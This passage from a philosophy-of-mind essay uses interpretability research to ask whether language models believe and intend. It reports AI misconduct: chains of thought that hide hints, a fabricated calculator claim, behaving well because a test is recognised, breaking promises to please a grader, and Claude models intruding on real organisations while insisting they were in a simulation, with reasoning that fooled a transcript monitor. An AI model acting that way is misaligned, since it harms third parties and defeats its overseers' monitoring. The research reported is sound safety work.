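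The difference may come from the methods. Steering can add a stronger signal than the model would normally produce, so it may show only that the model *can* follow a plan at that point. Ma and Rui instead used *patching*, which replaces activations with those from another run of the model and may better show what the model normally does. If so, planning a rhyme in this way is less common than Maar and colleagues conclude.

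Williams also considers *function vectors*, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A model given the prompt "rich, poor; young, old; up" usually continues with "down". Researchers can extract a compact representation of the task of finding opposites from the model's activations and use it to make the model perform the same task in other contexts. Williams and Tim Bayne suggest in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that such states may guide action somewhat as intentions do.

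Friedman and Duede report that Williams finds the first three marks at least partly present in both kinds of state. The states plausibly have a directive function, can be abstract, and can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, though this is a very short time compared with a plan to retire. He is more doubtful about commitment and planning. A model that has apparently selected "hat" as its rhyme may still write a line partly shaped by "cat", and the states rule each other out less strictly than a person's intentions do. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

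Friedman and Duede reply that people also have backup plans. The woman may intend to take the 11 but wait at a stop the 17 also serves, in case the 11 doesn't come. Her second choice affects where she waits, but she still intends to take the 11. This is a good reply, but she will take the 17 only if something goes wrong. Claude's switch to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit" looks like a fallback of this kind. It would look the same if the two words had been competing all along and neither had been chosen. To distinguish a fallback from competition, researchers would need to find out whether Claude ever writes the second word when nothing has interfered with the first.

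### Believing or only accepting

Friedman and Duede have a more general objection to inferring attitudes from a model's internals. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Suppose the woman believes that the bus will be on time. On the day of a job interview, she plans as if it will be late because she must not miss the interview. What she accepts depends on the stakes, though her beliefs should depend only on her evidence.

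A model's truth direction might track either belief or acceptance. A state of acceptance can also be accurate, guide what the model does, and fit with other states, so it could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. We normally tell the two attitudes apart by seeing how people act as the stakes and the evidence change, and existing probes are too crude to do this. Friedman and Duede therefore think researchers should begin by studying how a model behaves as they vary the instructions, the earlier conversation and the tools available, using tests that it would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capacity in question.

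Friedman and Duede use the example of a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the question or read about it, their stated opinions often changed, and so did their choices. Anyone deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation needs to know this. Friedman and Duede point out that we can state the finding without deciding whether the model believes anything.

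A representationalist can answer that the study also shows the limits of behavioural evidence. A model might say something new because it has changed its mind or because it is going along with the other speaker, and it might choose the same cutlery in either case. Evidence from the model's internals could help to distinguish these possibilities. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of belief is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists because behavioural evidence about models is limited, while researchers have complete access to what goes on inside them. But behavioural evidence is becoming less limited as agents take on longer tasks, and researchers with complete access to the numbers inside a model may not yet understand what those numbers do.

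The distinction between belief and acceptance does not give behaviour special priority either. Researchers could take probe readings while varying the stakes and the evidence separately. The reading for "The bus will be late" would look like acceptance if it rose when a job interview was at stake but the evidence stayed the same, and like belief if it changed only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede are right that nobody has yet designed a suitable set of examples, and until someone does, a successful truth probe is weak evidence of belief in particular. But their argument supports using probes in more varied settings as much as it supports putting behaviour first.

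Williams and colleagues argue that the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour is misleading. Researchers need to study behaviour to find out what a mechanism has to explain, and they test what a component does by changing it and observing how behaviour changes. Friedman and Duede also want to combine the two, so much of the disagreement is about where to begin. The disagreement would be deeper if someone claimed that the right behaviour was enough by itself for belief, since Block's machine would then have beliefs.

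### What Davidson and Hornsby would say

Davidson's and Hornsby's writings on machines aren't about systems like these, so we have to infer what their views imply. Davidson would probably say that a truth probe can't replace interpretation, because researchers rely on interpretation to build one. They choose statements that the model ought to get right, and they reject a probe whose readings don't fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein compare their accuracy condition to Davidson's principle that an interpreter must take a speaker to be mostly right, and they note that he too made coherence a condition of having beliefs. If a probe's readings conflicted with nearly everything a model said and did, Davidson could say that the probe had stopped measuring belief. Trusting the probe anyway would be the same mistake the researchers made when they trusted a firing pattern over the rest of the woman's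 conduct.

This is a good argument against treating a probe as the final test of belief, but it doesn't make probes useless. In Davidson's example of the radio receiver in the artificial man, inner facts count as well as behaviour, although Chalmers describes Davidson's interpreter as limited to behaviour. Davidson could also accept a reliable generalisation linking a truth direction to what a model believes, as long as it allowed exceptions.

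Davidson's other conditions for thought, such as a causal link to the things one thinks about, are less of an obstacle than they were in 1990. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection about causal links by noting that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model. Many models also learn from pictures. Unlike Davidson's example of a computer that printed flight times, a current model can answer many questions about flights and use that information to plan a journey. Davidson might still deny that the model has competing desires of its own.

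On Hornsby's view, a probe seems to show much less. She would probably count the features behind the rhyme as part of what enables the system to produce a couplet. In her terms, those features could not show that anyone chose the word "rabbit", because a description of them mentions no one who could choose it. She would first ask whether there is a subject at all. She treats people as a special case of animals, and a conversation thread is not an animal, so she could refuse to credit it with beliefs even if researchers found states that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

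Her comparison with the word processor does not justify that refusal. A word processor does very little that we could explain by beliefs, whereas a coding agent can change its plan when a test fails and carry on towards the same goal. Hornsby would need to say why only a living thing can really have reasons. She could borrow McDowell's answer, that signs have meaning for a frog because it lives competently in an environment. But then she would have to explain why working competently in an environment of files and messages isn't enough.

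## When internal evidence changes the account of why a model acted

Since 2025, researchers have used evidence about a model's activations or training to check several explanations of its actions in terms of beliefs and aims. In some cases the evidence favoured one reason over another, and in others it showed that an answer did not come from the steps in the model's own account. In one case, it gave researchers grounds to doubt that "believed" was the right word for what the model had done.

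### How a model adds 36 and 59

The researchers who found Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing its rhymes in advance also asked it to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn to add this way at school, so most readers would have accepted the explanation.

Circuit tracing instead showed two groups of features working on the sum at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt with last digits. It included a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is being added to one ending in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, and no step in the process corresponds to carrying the 1.

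The last-digit feature is also active in texts that don't mention addition. In one example, the model had to predict the year of a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is what we would expect if the features do what their labels suggest, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

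The model learned to add and to describe adding in different ways. Its training text contains many people explaining how they carried the 1, and it can write a similar explanation whether or not it followed those steps. (The shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings also seem to have explained themselves by what sounded plausible.)

When a person carries the 1, she does it deliberately and for a reason. The tracing replaced the explanation that the model carried the 1 with a non-intentional one, because no feature estimates a total or looks up a digit *for a reason*. But it did not affect the simpler explanation that the model wrote 95 because the user asked for the sum and the sum is 95. Similarly, someone who knows at once that 7 times 8 is 56 may have no idea how her memory produced the answer. McDowell could say that the tracing shows only what enables the model to add, but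 he would still have to accept that it refuted a claim about how the model worked out the sum, which is the kind of claim we make about people.

Other models may add differently. *A Geometric Calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes a model that adds by finding several remainders in parallel. For 6 plus 8, it finds that the answer leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Together with other remainders, these identify 14. A fault in calculating one of the remainders would produce different mistakes from a failure to carry, so the details of the method matter when explaining why the model got a sum wrong.

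### Hints that a model uses but does not mention

*Reasoning models* write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and readers tend to take it as the explanation of the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it is by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model chose C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably changed its answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

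The hint pointing to A explains the model's choice better than the considerations it wrote down, which we might cite at first. Both explanations give a reason, since a professor's opinion is a good ground for choosing an answer. The researchers could decide between them by comparing answers, without examining any activations.

Circuit tracing can help us choose between two explanations that fit the same text. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku included problems that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one case the model claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. In another, the user had suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from that answer to a cosine value that would produce it. The researchers called the first case "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking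 without regard for the truth, and the second "motivated reasoning". When the problem required only the square root of 0.64, the model worked it out as it said it had.

The distinction matters because a model that works backwards from a user's suggestion will tend to confirm the user's mistakes. But researchers could also have detected this working backwards without tracing, by changing the suggested answer and checking whether the model's value for the cosine changed with it. That test would have required many replies, while tracing gave them evidence from one.

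Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that a chain of thought may now omit more of what led to the answer, but they don't show that newer models leave out hints more often, since they come from different tests.

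### Behaving well in a test

Suppose a model refuses to cheat in a safety test. Its developers may say it refused because it is honest, but it may have refused because it recognised that it was being tested. The same problem arose with the donor at the charity dinner, who might have kept his money if nobody would know. With a model, researchers can try to suppress the activations that represent being tested and rerun the test.

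In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add *type hints*, which are optional labels in computer code, only when it believed it was being evaluated. They then steered its activations away from a pattern associated with being tested. The model stopped adding most of the labels, even when the prompt contained clear signs of a test. The researchers had extracted the pattern from the model before this training, so the steering did not simply remove the trained habit.

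Anthropic's researchers tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release that year, without first training it to behave differently in tests. When they suppressed some of its representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often. If the suppression had no other relevant effect, part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The model may also have had other reasons to behave well, since it still did so most of the time even with those representations suppressed.

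Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns a model's activations into readable English, which gives researchers another way to look for unspoken recognition of tests. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the translations indicated the model registered "this is an evaluation" on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding test, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. So the model seems to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers still have to intervene to find out whether this recognition affects what the model does.

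*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such intervention on Claude Fable 5. When researchers steered against the model's representation of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs during training, the model behaved differently and earned lower scores. We would expect this if the model had been using its idea of the grader to decide what to do. But steering can also lower scores by making a model worse at its work in general. A useful check is to steer equally strongly in a random direction and see whether the scores fall as far.

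### What a label on a feature can establish

Researchers can measure a pattern inside a model exactly, but when they say it represents being tested, they are interpreting it based on when it occurs and what it does.

A pattern labelled "being tested" might instead represent text that looks artificial, or the fact that somebody will judge the answer. Suppressing the pattern could change the model's behaviour whichever it represents, but the label would have to be right for us to conclude that the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

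The patterns researchers find also depend on their methods. A common technique may find a single broad feature with one setting and several narrower ones with another. Many researchers see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct division into parts, since biologists study cells or whole organs depending on what they want to explain. If they are right, we can't settle what a model's reason was just by finding the right list of features. We also have to ask which description makes the best sense of its behaviour, which is close to what Davidson said about people.

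Some labels are still better than others. The label on the last-digit feature led to a precise and correct prediction of what would happen when researchers replaced the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard than agreement with a model's outputs. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activations in the model's successive layers. Carrying the 1 gives the same answer as the model on every sum the model gets right, but its intermediate steps don't match the model's.

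Translations of activations into English are harder to check because a language model writes them. Dubach notes that they can contain false claims and that they depend on which layer researchers examine. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has also moved from trying to understand every mechanism in a model to work that can be used sooner for safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. For now, researchers usually have to judge a claim about a model's reasons with only a partial account of how the model works.

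### Teaching models what their graders want

Højmark and colleagues found a way to test a model's reasons without identifying any feature. They wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, a model's tendency to do what it believes the grader rewards. This is usually hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that cares only about its score behaves like one that cares about the developers' wishes.

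The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Both copies then did a coding exercise in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete it only by breaking that promise.

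The instructions did not state the grader's preference because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers hoped to see. The documents also had to describe both the grader and the users, because in earlier trials that described only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. In that case, a model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please its users.

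The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. If we had seen only the late version that kept its word 91 per cent of the time, we might have said it valued honesty. But the comparison suggests it kept its word largely because it thought the grader was rewarding honesty.

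Alternatively, the late version may simply have taken the documents more seriously. To test this, the researchers compared every pair of authorities on harmless choices of coding style. Over the training run, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. The effect of the documents changed little when the grader was not involved. The method also gave mostly correct results on models they had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

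As a side effect of the training, both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than the model had before it was trained on the documents, perhaps because the documents discussed honesty so much. Some copies also produced garbled text, which the researchers discarded. So the table doesn't show how often the original models would break a promise. The difference between the two copies is more informative, because both were trained on similar documents about honesty, which differed mainly in who wanted it.

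This evidence lets us choose between two reasons explanations in a way that Hornsby could accept. It concerns what the model would do if it thought differently, just as her remark concerned which bus the passenger would have taken. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's weights to find this out, but they didn't need to know how the weights stored the new belief. Their method can't show why the model cares about the grader, because the model would behave the same way in this experiment whether it wanted approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

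### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In 2026 several Claude models entered the computer systems of real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained most of these attacks by the models' false belief that the systems were part of the exercise. This is a reasons explanation, and it also partly excuses the models, as it would an actor who injures a colleague with a knife he thinks is a prop.

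In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had said about their beliefs. The researchers had replayed the incidents from chosen points, changed the evidence the models saw, and recorded what the models did next. They studied three models closely, and each needs a different explanation.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, as the July report already acknowledged. When the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of replays, as before. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit prohibition stopped it completely. So the model seems to have acted because it thought it had permission.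 When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, so it had hardly examined this belief.

The second was an internal research model that spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly decided it was a replica. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real, it stopped in every replay, but it never stopped when they inserted one that its surroundings were simulated. The July explanation fits this model fairly well, since what it took to be true made a large difference to what it did.

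But its belief was not a fair response to the evidence. During the tests it counted 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same observations one at a time counted 66 per cent. It also seems to have kept going partly because it had no accepted way to give up. When the researchers offered it a way to abandon the task without penalty soon after its original target had disappeared, it always accepted.

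Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, even as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Separate copies of the model, shown its observations in isolation, judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described what it saw as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone who knows she is in a flight simulator is right to interpret a realistic runway differently from someone who sees a photograph of it. Anthropic had told the model that everything was simulated, and security exercises often include realistic details. A model that trusted its instructions could reasonably have explained away a lot of evidence to the contrary, so we need a sign that it was responding to something other than the evidence.

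The researchers found several such signs. They interrupted replays to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It often said yes around the time it committed to its plan but much less often later, although nothing it had learned made it more likely that it was in a simulation. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of replies when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

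In the most useful experiment, researchers made the model's surroundings look more clearly real just before it committed to a harmful step. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took the step in about 45 per cent of replays either way. In one, it remarked that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had been acting on a belief that nothing was real, doubting that belief should have made it more cautious.

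The model seems to have taken for granted that it was dealing with a simulation for as long as it could, so it would also be wrong to say that it simply knew the truth and didn't care. When the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. They also found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

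That is closer to what Friedman and Duede call acceptance than to belief. But the woman with a job interview planned as if her bus would be late because that was safer, whereas the model adopted the assumption that let it continue. Here the evidence gave us a reason to stop using the concept of belief in the explanation, at least without qualification, and not only to replace one belief with another.

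Part of what the model did may have no explanation in terms of reasons. When the researchers reminded it to leave systems outside the exercise alone, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. The instruction was an equally good reason to stop in both cases. The model seems to have continued partly because of its own recent activity, like the passenger who boards the number 11 out of habit on a day when she knows it is diverted.

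The evidence from activations added little to the case against the July explanation. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the English translation of its activations indicated that the surroundings were real. Another tool detected patterns associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in the text when the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a control. Some translations also described the model as building a justification for continuing, but it was writing an argument that it could continue, so they may only have described the text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

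Training may explain why the model reasoned this way. Many of its training tasks were simulations, so it may have learned to assume one whenever it was unsure. Anthropic also compared it with a version given more of the training meant to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. These facts may help explain why the model went on, much as the drug explains why the accountant wanted to gamble, but they were not the model's reasons for doing so.

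Accepting the model's own explanation also made monitoring less effective. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. When the transcripts included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.
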